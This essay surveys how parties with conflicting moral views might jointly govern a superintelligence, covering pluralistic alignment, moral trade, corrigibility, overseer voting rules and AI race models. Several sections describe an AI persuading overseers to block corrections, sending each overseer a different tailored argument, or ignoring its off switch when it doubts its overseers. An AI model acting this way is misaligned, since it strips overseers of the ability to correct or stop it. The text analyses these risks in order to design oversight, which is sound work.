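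Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control, partly because they value their own freedom, and might insist that AI do the most for the worst off. The method depends on somebody's judgement of what these imaginary people would choose, and real parties could dispute that judgement.

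Sunstein's approach would allow a project's overseers to approve or forbid particular actions without agreeing on principles. Suppose two overseers both want the system to refuse when a healthy teenager or a confused old man asks for help to die. One thinks that killing is always wrong, and the other thinks that neither person can give proper consent. They will disagree if a dying woman who understands her situation makes the same request. A system that learned from their earlier decisions would have to generalise either to refusing her or to helping her, and the overseers might not know which until she asked.

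*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well language models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though some models followed the intended process much more closely than others. Overseers who check only a system's decisions may therefore not notice that it is acting on the wrong values.

### Trading across issues

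Parties that want different rules can still make a moral trade if they care most about different things. In one example from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2015 paper on such trades, a person who worries about animals gives money to fight poverty, and in return a person who worries about poverty stops eating meat. Both think the exchange makes the world better, though neither has changed their mind about morality.

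Suppose two parties to a joint project disagree about how the system should handle assisted dying and treat farm animals. The table shows how much each party values getting its own way on each issue.

| | Assisted dying | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Party 2 | 2 | 8 |

If they toss a coin on each issue, party 1 gets 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 on average, and party 2 gets 1 + 4 = 5. If party 1 instead decides about assisted dying and party 2 decides about farm animals, party 1 gets 9 and party 2 gets 8. They would need a common scale to add their scores together, but not to see that both do better this way. Party 1 only has to compare 9 with 5 on its own scale, and party 2 only has to compare 8 with 5 on its own.

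Now suppose both parties value assisted dying at 9 and the other issue at 1. The coin tosses still give each of them 5 on average. If they divide the issues, whoever decides about assisted dying gets 9 and the other party gets 1, so the other party has no reason to accept. Any change that improves one party's result makes the other's worse. The parties disagree about each issue as much as they did in the earlier case, but the trade worked there because they had different priorities.

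Parties also need a way to choose among deals, since there may be several that both prefer to no deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that gives the highest product when the two parties' gains are multiplied together. Each party's gain is what it gets under the deal minus what it would get if the talks failed. With coin tosses as the fallback, dividing the issues gives gains of 4 and 3 and a product of 12, and no other deal has a higher product.

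We can use the same method to see how much power matters. Suppose party 1 is stronger and would win each dispute 70% of the time if the talks failed. Its fallback is then 7 and party 2's is 3. Nash's solution is still to divide the issues, for 9 and 8, so party 1 gains nothing from its extra strength. But if both parties value the issues at 9 and 1, no deal can improve on 7 and 3 for both of them, and party 1's strength determines the result. A larger advantage can change the result even when the parties have different priorities. If party 1 would win 90% of the time, Nash's solution gives it a 7/16 chance of deciding about farm animals in addition to its own main issue, which leaves it with about 9.4 and party 2 with 4.5.

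Real deals also require trust. Ord points out that each party needs to know that the other will keep its promise and would not have done the same thing without the deal. If the meat-eater was about to become a vegetarian anyway, the animal lover has given something up for nothing. Parties may also lie about their priorities. Party 2 could pretend to care deeply about assisted dying and demand something extra for giving way. A ruthless party could even threaten to do something terrible unless it gets concessions. Forethought counts such threats among the risks of having many powerholders.

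### Different rules for different communities

Parties that can't find a common rule or a good trade could let the system behave differently for different people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a language model to do this.

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It would tell the dying woman why some people think assisted dying is a mercy and others think it is killing. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
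- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies. If the woman asked for Catholic advice, it would give her that, and her neighbour could ask the same model for a humanist's view.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If 60% of the public would explain her options and 40% would urge her against them, then four women in ten who asked would hear only arguments against.

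The distributional version is useful for predicting opinion polls, but few people would want it used for medical advice. Ordinary training also seems to make models worse at matching the spread of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, on a scale where 0 means that the two distributions are identical. After Google's small Gemma model was trained on human preferences or similar data, its distance from people's answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States. The distance between Japanese and American answers was only 0.26. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

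Researchers have made some progress on the Overton version. An earlier system combined a general model with several models of particular communities and used another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single small model can learn to give Overton-style answers directly.

Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. In a country where nine people in ten disapprove of homosexuality, this definition could admit the majority's view and exclude the minority's. The makers of steerable models similarly have to decide which perspectives to allow. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026)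 therefore recommends that developers specify whose judgements count, such as those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. This makes the choice visible but does not show which choice is right. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that all three versions say too little about how people organise and contest their values, including the role of power and institutions.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious argument for separate rules in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They think much work on alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got a different but consistent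 geometry, which works better on the surface of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues propose to drop convergence in the same way and see what a theory of AI safety would look like if disagreement never ended.

In support, they point to disagreements that have survived education, debate and freedom from domination. Parfit's and Yudkowsky's claims were about ideal conditions, so these disagreements don't refute them. But a project that has to make decisions within a few years can't wait for ideal conditions, so it may have to plan for lasting disagreement even if Parfit was right.

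Leibo and colleagues think that conventions, laws and institutions hold societies together without shared values underneath. They borrow the image of a quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours. They would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with the question of how people can live together. They recommend that AI systems know a great deal about their situation, that communities be able to adapt the systems they use, that the systems keep learning from approval and disapproval, and that many overlapping authorities share the power to set rules.

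Under such an arrangement, a Dutch hospital and a Catholic hospice could each adapt the same underlying model, and the dying woman would get different answers from them. The company that made the model would keep some basic safety rules in every version, so the parties would still need to agree on those rules or let the company choose them.

Leibo and colleagues also reject the usual distinction between facts and opinions, because they think standards of evidence vary between cultures like other norms. This goes further than their argument requires. Two communities can disagree about assisted dying, but if they want to check that each other's systems are obeying an agreement, they need to accept the same evidence of a violation.

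### When everyone must live with one answer

Suppose a superintelligence could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A hot country might want this and a cold one might not. They can't follow separate rules, because they share one atmosphere. The superintelligence could describe both positions in a single answer, but it would have to choose whether to spray the particles. A common principle such as protecting human life would not settle the matter if cooling saved people from heat in one region and caused a drought in another.

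Trade could help if the states also disagreed about something else. For example, the cold country might accept the cooling in return for a say over fishing rights if it cared more about fish than about the weather. If both states cared most about the temperature, they would be in the same position as the two parties that both valued the issues at 9 and 1.

Leibo and colleagues could reply that societies settle such questions all the time. People obey laws they dislike because they think the procedure was fair, because the state forces them to, because they benefit from the system as a whole, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues give the example of the federal government enforcing desegregation in American schools after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. White segregationists didn't have to change their minds before the law could take effect.

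The example shows that a society can impose a single answer without moral agreement, but the US government had courts and soldiers to enforce it. States in a joint project have no government above them. They could make some decisions easier to accept by making them temporary, for instance by trying the cooling for five years. That doesn't work for irreversible decisions, and the decision to build a superintelligence may be one. A country that wanted nobody to build one couldn't have its own part of the world where superintelligence doesn't exist.

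### Values that forbid a deal

In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about possible peace deals. Some participants considered the issues at stake, such as land or the refugees' right of return, sacred and not for sale. When the researchers added money to a deal, these participants became angrier and more supportive of violence. They reacted less angrily when the other side made a painful symbolic concession over something it held sacred.

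Leibo and colleagues cite this study to show that people may put sacred values above survival. It also shows that moral trade can go wrong. A believer who thinks assisted dying is murder may be insulted if someone offers to treat hens better in exchange for her dropping her objection.

But an absolute value doesn't always prevent a trade. A party that would never give way on assisted dying can still give way on farm animals, and another party that cares mostly about farm animals may be happy with that. Trading is harder when both parties hold absolute and opposite views on the same question, or when one thinks that tolerating the other's conduct would make it complicit, as an opponent of abortion might.

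A defender of separate rules could address complicity by borrowing from medicine. Many countries that allow assisted dying let doctors refuse to take part, and a joint project could likewise let each party withhold staff, money and computing power from actions it considered gravely wrong. This would protect consciences with fairly little burden on the project, but someone who wants to save the patient or the fetus will not be satisfied with merely not taking part herself.

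Rawls limited his overlapping consensus to the doctrines of "reasonable" people, who are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do. He thought a just society would have to keep the rest in check. This limit makes agreement easier, but somebody has to decide who is unreasonable. If a project's founders decided, they could exclude anyone whose views were inconvenient.

Developers can't avoid the problem by building a more flexible model. Sorensen and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can shift between different trade-offs among values, but they concede that such tests don't suit people who think some values can't be traded off at all. Leibo and colleagues would answer that the parties don't need to resolve a clash of sacred values as long as they can keep it from becoming violent. Societies with deep religious divisions have often achieved this modest aim, though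 usually on questions where each side could mostly leave the other alone.

### Those with no seat at the table

An agreement can benefit every party to it at the expense of someone outside it. In the trade between the two parties, party 2 decided how the system would treat farm animals, and the hens had no say. If party 2 had cared about cheap eggs instead of cages, the two would have agreed just as easily and the hens would have been worse off.

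In 1948, European powers still ruled most of Africa, so the 58 governments that could vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did not represent most Africans. Colonised people could later use the Declaration's language against their rulers, but hens and people who haven't been born yet can't do that. Even adults may not dare to argue too hard for unusual values if they depend on the goodwill of powerholders, as Forethought notes.

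One option is to appoint guardians for those who can't speak for themselves. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two guardians now act for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes of the river and the other by the government. A joint project could give guardians for animals and future generations a vote, or even a veto. The parties would still have to agree on who deserves a guardian. Those who think a fetus is a person would want one for fetuses, so the parties would still have to argue about abortion when choosing whom to represent.

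Parties could also choose rules behind a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know who they would be. If they didn't know which generation they belonged to, they would have a reason to protect all of them. If they also didn't know whether they would be human, they might abolish battery cages immediately. But Rawls did not extend the veil to animals, and a party that thinks animals matter little would see no reason to do so.

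AI systems could also be excluded from the negotiations. As an alternative to forcing AI to comply with human values, Sekatskaya proposes "contractual alignment", in which people and AI systems make a bargain that benefits both, so the AI has its own reasons to keep it. This would include AI systems that can negotiate and have something to offer, but it would not help hens or digital minds too simple or docile to bargain.

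A community's leaders also don't represent all of its members. If a religious community adapts its AI system to its own norms, a gay teenager there may have nobody else to ask for advice. Leibo and colleagues would limit communities with "broader societal constraints" and give individual users some authority. They describe prohibitions on extreme acts, such as war crimes, as practical rules that protect a diverse society rather than as timeless truths. They deny that this is relativism, because researchers can rigorously study which institutions help people live together, whatever norms those people have.

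Their reply answers the charge that anything goes, but it doesn't give the teenager much protection, because a community can be peaceful and stable while treating some of its members badly. Gabriel is firmer, and thinks it may be necessary to build limits into AI that override a society's oppressive practices, even if most people there support them. Those limits would come from outside the community, so its leaders could fairly call them an imposition.

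### When the balance of power changes

In 1598 Henry IV of France ended decades of religious war with the Edict of Nantes, which gave Protestants limited rights to worship and let them keep fortified towns. By 1629 the crown had defeated them and taken away their military strength. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict, and perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled the country.

Rawls called such a truce a *modus vivendi*. Each side keeps to the terms because it isn't strong enough to win, and would break them if it were. He thought an overlapping consensus would last longer, because the parties support its principles for moral reasons and would still support them if they became stronger. For example, someone who believes God wants faith to be voluntary has no reason to start persecuting heretics when her church becomes the majority.

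It is hard to tell which kind of agreement one has, because a state that sincerely supports shared oversight and a state that is waiting for a chance to take control will both sign the same document. Mistaking one for the other could be much more dangerous with superintelligence than it was in France, because a party that secretly gained control of the system might become stronger than all the others together. Moral trades are at risk too, especially if the parties receive their benefits at different times. If party 1 gets its way on assisted dying this year and party 2 must wait ten years for the farms to change, party 1 may be strong enough by then to break its promise.

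Rawls hoped that a truce could grow into an arrangement people value for its own sake. This may happen after they have lived peacefully with their neighbours for a generation, as it eventually did with many European Catholics and Protestants. But it took them a very long time, and a superintelligence might change the balance of power within a few years.

Leibo and colleagues would prevent the problem by keeping power divided. They regard attempts to seize power as normal for both people and machines, and want institutions that stop any single group or system from becoming dominant. A powerful AI might manipulate the feedback meant to correct it, but they argue that many independent sources of feedback would be harder to corrupt than one. This is plausible as long as the sources are independent and the systems are roughly equal in strength. They don't show how to keep that balance if one system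 becomes far more capable than the rest.

The parties could also build their agreement into the superintelligence, so that it would refuse to break the terms for anyone, including a party that had become dominant. This would make the trade about farm animals much safer for party 2. It would also require solving the technical problem of alignment, and it risks lock-in. If the governments of 1948 had made their settlement permanent, it might have included European rule in Africa. The parties could allow amendments if most of them consented, but then a dominant party could possibly bribe or threaten enough of the others to get the amendments it wanted.

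## Does keeping the system safe require moral agreement at all?

Parties that don't trust one another's promises might still agree that a superintelligence should not kill them all. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that people disagree enormously about religion and about right and wrong, but most would agree that the destruction of all life on Earth is bad. They also hold that nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI. If they are right, a party that won the argument about assisted dying tomorrow still could not have engineers build a superintelligence that acted on the verdict.

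Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to treat whether to rush ahead as a separate question from what to do with a superintelligence if somebody learned to build one safely. They think discussing the second question now is a trap, because it makes superintelligence look like a prize. A government has a reason to finish first if it expects its rival's values to rule the world otherwise, but not if it expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers. If the second question ever becomes practical, they would still recommend coherent extrapolated volition for all living humans, but they don't want it to distract negotiators today.

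They conclude that countries should agree on an international ban, which is of limited help to parties that intend to build the system together. People with opposite moralities can all refrain from building something, but once they start to build, the argument holds only until somebody learns to load values into the machine. That could happen halfway through a project, and whichever party then had the best access to the machine would be in a strong position. Parties that foresee this will want to bargain about values beforehand.

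People who all want to survive can also disagree about which risks to take. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there would be about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if people developed AI in the fastest and easiest way. In the transcript, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin published, Christiano adds that any such number is subjective and that someone else might say 10% or 90%. Two people with identical values could therefore vote differently on a ban, and the evidence that would settle their disagreement might come too late.

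### A system that accepts correction

Parties that want to build a system despite their moral disagreements could aim to make it corrigible, give it tasks that nobody objects to, and leave contested values for later. They could then continue to debate questions such as abortion for decades without the system deciding the answer.

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives one reason a machine might accept correction. If it is unsure what people want, an order to stop is evidence about what they want. Suppose a system thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets a person who knows the plan's value decide, she permits the plan only when it is good. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the system does better by leaving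 its off switch alone.

But if she judges correctly only 55% of the time, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 0.55 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.45 × 10 = 1.5, and the system would do better to ignore her. This is a problem for overseers who disagree about morality, because a system that treats orders as evidence of what people want may learn little from ten states that give contradictory orders. Engineers could try to make the system obey whatever its opinion of its overseers, but nobody has shown how to do this in a superintelligence.

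A corrigible system also has to act between corrections. If the dying woman asks for advice, the system will answer or refuse before any overseer sees the conversation. The parties could limit the system to subjects such as battery design, but they would lose much of what they wanted a superintelligence for.

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold think safety and moral reasoning cannot be separated. People treat strangers and animals badly, so a superintelligence no better than its makers would magnify their faults. Price and Vold therefore want machines that are ethically superior to people, but they worry that we might end up in a "well-curated moral zoo". For example, even a fair system for allocating health care would leave senior doctors with less discretion. The philosophers' argument applies mainly to a system that acts on its own judgement. It is weaker for one that proposes a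 plan and waits for approval, although the people who approve the plan then need the moral judgement that the machine lacks.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A safety rule also has to balance risk against benefit, and people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the rule. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that a superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, but that waiting a year would make it less likely to kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it reduced that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). Someone who also counts future generations might wait a year for a much smaller reduction, while someone who is dying may not want to wait at all.

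Deciding whether evidence is strong enough to act on requires a view about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies it to tests of AI systems. Whoever sets the pass mark has to decide what is good enough, which errors matter and to whom. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to get there, instead of simply whether it is aligned.

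LaCroix also claims that nobody can measure misalignment at all when the goal is sufficiently complex, since a reliable measure of the gap between the system's goal and the true one would let developers close it. This seems too strong, because overseers may be able to detect a large failure without a complete theory of human values, just as a house buyer can notice a leaking roof without being able to specify a perfect house. Parties that want only to avoid catastrophe need to detect large failures, so they may need much less agreement than LaCroix's argument suggests. They still have to agree on what chance of catastrophe to accept.

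### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement of this limited kind on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI sets out two principles for shared standards:

- There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.
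- To go beyond each successive capability threshold, developers should have to demonstrate that they have sufficient safeguards.

Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. At the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always split its probability equally between two possibilities, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 2.

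OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested this measure eight days earlier. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be, so a limit in that range would be a precaution.

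Commentators on Pachocki's essay welcomed the data but doubted that perplexity could serve as a limit by itself. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure, so a perplexity limit would have missed it. The scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. But an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better guide than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same computing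 power.

Better measurements would still leave parts of the proposal unsettled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

| Part of an agreement | Technical question | Political question |
|---|---|---|
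| Measure | Do perplexity and other tests track what a model can do? | Who may see commercially sensitive scores? |
| First limit | At what point can people no longer monitor a model? | How large a risk of losing control is acceptable, and for what benefit? |
| Safeguards | Do they still work on a more capable model? | Who judges the demonstration? |
| Higher limits | Have safety methods or human abilities improved? | How much smarter than people may AI become? |
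| Enforcement | Can inspectors detect a breach? | Who may punish a company or a state? |

Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls this "a very deep question" that society will face soon. Neither he nor Brockman proposes a way for society to answer it.

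Their proposal also depends on the moral view that people should remain in control of the future. Most people probably share this view, but those who hope that humanity will give way to worthy successors do not. People who share it may still disagree about who should be in control, since a superintelligence that obeyed a single president would still be under human control. Altman and Brockman want competition between many companies, partly to prevent such a concentration of power.

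Competition, as well as moral disagreement, can prevent an agreement about safety. OpenAI called for shared safety principles in November 2025 (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*), but a year later it still did not know whether its competitors followed comparable standards. The leading laboratories probably have more similar moral views than the world's governments do, but each loses money if it alone slows down.

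### Ten parties with one system

Suppose ten parties have agreed on a limit and now share control of a system. If all ten must approve a correction, and each independently approves a needed one 95% of the time, it passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so even careful overseers would leave a known fault in place after four votes in ten. They could vote again, and would need about 1.7 votes on average if the chances stayed the same. That delay may be acceptable if the fault does little harm in the meantime. Requiring only nine approvals raises the chance of passing on the first vote to 91%, and requiring eight raises it to 99%.

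If any one of the ten parties can stop the system, and each wrongly stops a sound decision 5% of the time, together they would stop about 40% of sound decisions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But this rule also gives the best chance of stopping a dangerous decision. The table assumes that danger is hard to see, so each party independently recognises it only 30% of the time.

| Parties needed to stop the system | Sound decisions blocked | Dangerous decisions stopped |
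|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 62% |
| 6 | almost 0% | 5% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous decisions are and how much harm they do. If one decision in a thousand is dangerous, letting one party stop the system instead of requiring two is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous decision is more than about 2,600 times as bad as blocking a sound one. Letting one party stop it would therefore clearly be worthwhile if the danger were human extinction, but not if it were a badly planned railway.

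These figures change if the parties do not judge independently. If all ten rely on the same report and vote as one, they pass a needed correction 95% of the time and block only 5% of sound decisions, but they also recognise danger only 30% of the time. Moral disagreement affects the vote differently. If a correction would make the system more willing to help with assisted dying, a state that considers assisted dying murder will reject it every time, not just 5% of the time, so the correction cannot pass under a unanimity rule.

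One response is to make it easy to stop the system and hard to change its values. A wrongful stop usually causes a delay, while the harm from a missed danger may be permanent. A high threshold for changing values also makes it harder for a few parties to turn the system to their own purposes. The project might let one party pause the system for three days, require three parties to extend the pause, and require nine to change its values. With the figures above, at least one party would pause 40% of sound decisions, but three or more would want to extend the pause for only about 1%. The parties could investigate during the pause. If this raised each party's chance of recognising danger to 60%, they would pause and then block about 96% of dangerous decisions.

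The arrangement has drawbacks. Stopping a system that runs hospitals or cools the planet may do harm, and a party could threaten repeated pauses to extract concessions. In the old Polish–Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do so, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws. If the system's original values are bad, the rule that keeps a faction from making them worse also makes them harder to improve.

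### How a system could divide its overseers

A capable system could also try to influence the vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the policy again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who chatted about something non-political.

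Ordinary online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI raised it by about 14 points in the experiments with the workers and debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI, they raised agreement by 9.7 points.

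The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

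In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But the AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later.

These participants took part in paid online studies, and no one tested whether an AI could talk trained officials out of shutting it down. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Its effect faded over time, but that would not protect overseers much, because a system could win a vote by persuading them for only a day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could influence its auditors. According to Christiano, current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate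 people to get high scores.

The voting rule affects how many overseers a system has to persuade. In the study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a system had the same chance of changing each overseer's mind, independently of the others. If all ten overseers want to correct the system and the rule requires unanimity, it can block the correction by persuading just one of them, which it has a 99.9% chance of doing (1 − 0.52¹⁰). If all ten want to stop it and any one of them can, it has to persuade all ten, and the chance of that is less than 0.1% (0.48¹⁰). This is another reason to make the system easy to stop.

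Moral disagreement would give the system more ways to persuade its overseers. Just as parties can accept the same rule for different reasons, the system could give each overseer a different reason to reject the same correction. It might tell a religious state that the correction would weaken respect for life, and a secular one that it would limit patients' freedom. The overseers could compare the messages they receive and limit the system to short messages sent at a human pace. It might still argue as well as a champion debater, so they would also need their own way to check its claims.

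### After the launch

Kaplan concedes that his designs determine only a system's starting values, and any system that keeps learning might change. If each of 100 updates has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful change that nobody notices, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Overseers who compare each version only with the one before could also miss a gradual change, because many small, acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. They would need to compare each version with the original as well.

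A system can also become harmful even if its goal stays the same. LaCroix gives the example of software that uses records of past arrests to predict where crime will happen. Police patrol the places it identifies and make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The software was meant to reduce crime, but it sends the police back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. LaCroix concludes that any solution that assumes a fixed goal, stable information and a single set of interests will eventually fail.

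LaCroix therefore regards alignment as a continuing task for institutions. Regulators and review boards would decide which goals a system may pursue, independent auditors would report on what it does, and the people it affects could contest decisions. He expects alignment to become harder as systems take on more kinds of work and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had one precise task and few people had conflicting interests in it. This supports starting with a narrow system.

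Some philosophers think it is enough for the parties to agree on a fair procedure. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can still give a system a badly specified goal, and that the parties may be unable to see what the system is doing. Those with more money and expertise will also have more influence over the procedure. These are good reasons to keep auditing a system after launch, but LaCroix writes mostly about systems that their owners can withdraw. No institution can govern a superintelligence that has stopped accepting corrections, so the parties would have to make it corrigible before relying on anything else he recommends.

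The parties' own values will change too. Australians, for example, now value obedience in children much less than they did four decades ago. Many Australian parents would want to change an AI tutor that still taught by the earlier standard, even though its values had not drifted.

Overseers with different moral views may also disagree about whether a change in the system is a fault. Suppose it starts refusing to plan battery farms. An animal advocate might think it has learned something, while a government that wants cheap eggs might demand a repair. The parties could avoid this argument by agreeing in advance that any change in the system's values is a fault unless they have authorised it. They would then restore the old values before voting on the new ones. This rule does not require them to agree about hens, but if nine of the ten must approve a change in values, two governments that want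 cheap eggs could keep battery farms going indefinitely by voting against the change.

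## Could rival governments and companies run such a project together?

Parties that expect to lose votes in a shared project could build separate systems instead. An animal advocate and a government that wants cheap eggs would each get a system that does what they want, and neither would need the other's permission to switch it on. But nobody could then stop a developer that wrongly believed its system was safe.

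### When each developer decides alone

Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of unsafe system. Each studies it carefully and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, and adding developers makes it more likely that one is badly mistaken.

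Bostrom and his colleagues assumed that everyone wants the common good and that people differ only in their estimates. Moral disagreement makes the problem worse. If one of the five developers cares so much about curing the sick quickly that it accepts weaker evidence, and so has a 50% chance of releasing the system, the overall chance of release rises to 67%. Ten or eleven careful developers would together produce the same risk.

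The paper recommends that someone who could act alone should defer to some extent to what the group would decide. If a release needed approval from three of the five careful developers, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%, though they would also hold back some good systems. The 41% chance of a mistaken release when each can act alone is probably too high for real developers, because their judgements are not independent.

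Developers who know about this problem may still hurry if they fear losing. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

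Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of finishing first rises by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing to a safe rival. But the cut also costs it *d* whenever it wins, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* equal teams. The gain and the cost balance when *e* × *s*/μ = 1/*n*. Each team therefore chooses *s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ at 1, the results are:

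| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% |

If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is no better than a catastrophe. A government might think this if it expected its rival to use a superintelligence to impose an alien morality on everyone. If *e* were 0.2, the government would think a rival's safe victory was 80% as good as its own, and it would have no reason to take risks. A deal that guaranteed the losers a decent share of the benefits would lower *e* without changing anyone's mind about morality.

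Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is just behind has a good reason to cut back on safety. Inspectors who reported how advanced each laboratory was could therefore increase the danger, unless they could also assure each side that the other wasn't neglecting safety. The model covers a single race with one winner, and nobody has measured μ or *e* for real laboratories, so its percentages are only illustrations.

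### The case for many systems

In *Plural AI* (2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues for spreading AI as widely as possible. He thinks the greater danger is that one group will control it. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to America and reading uncensored books. Naam considers AI an information technology, more like the printing press than a nuclear weapon. He quotes a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and so required full control of the presses.

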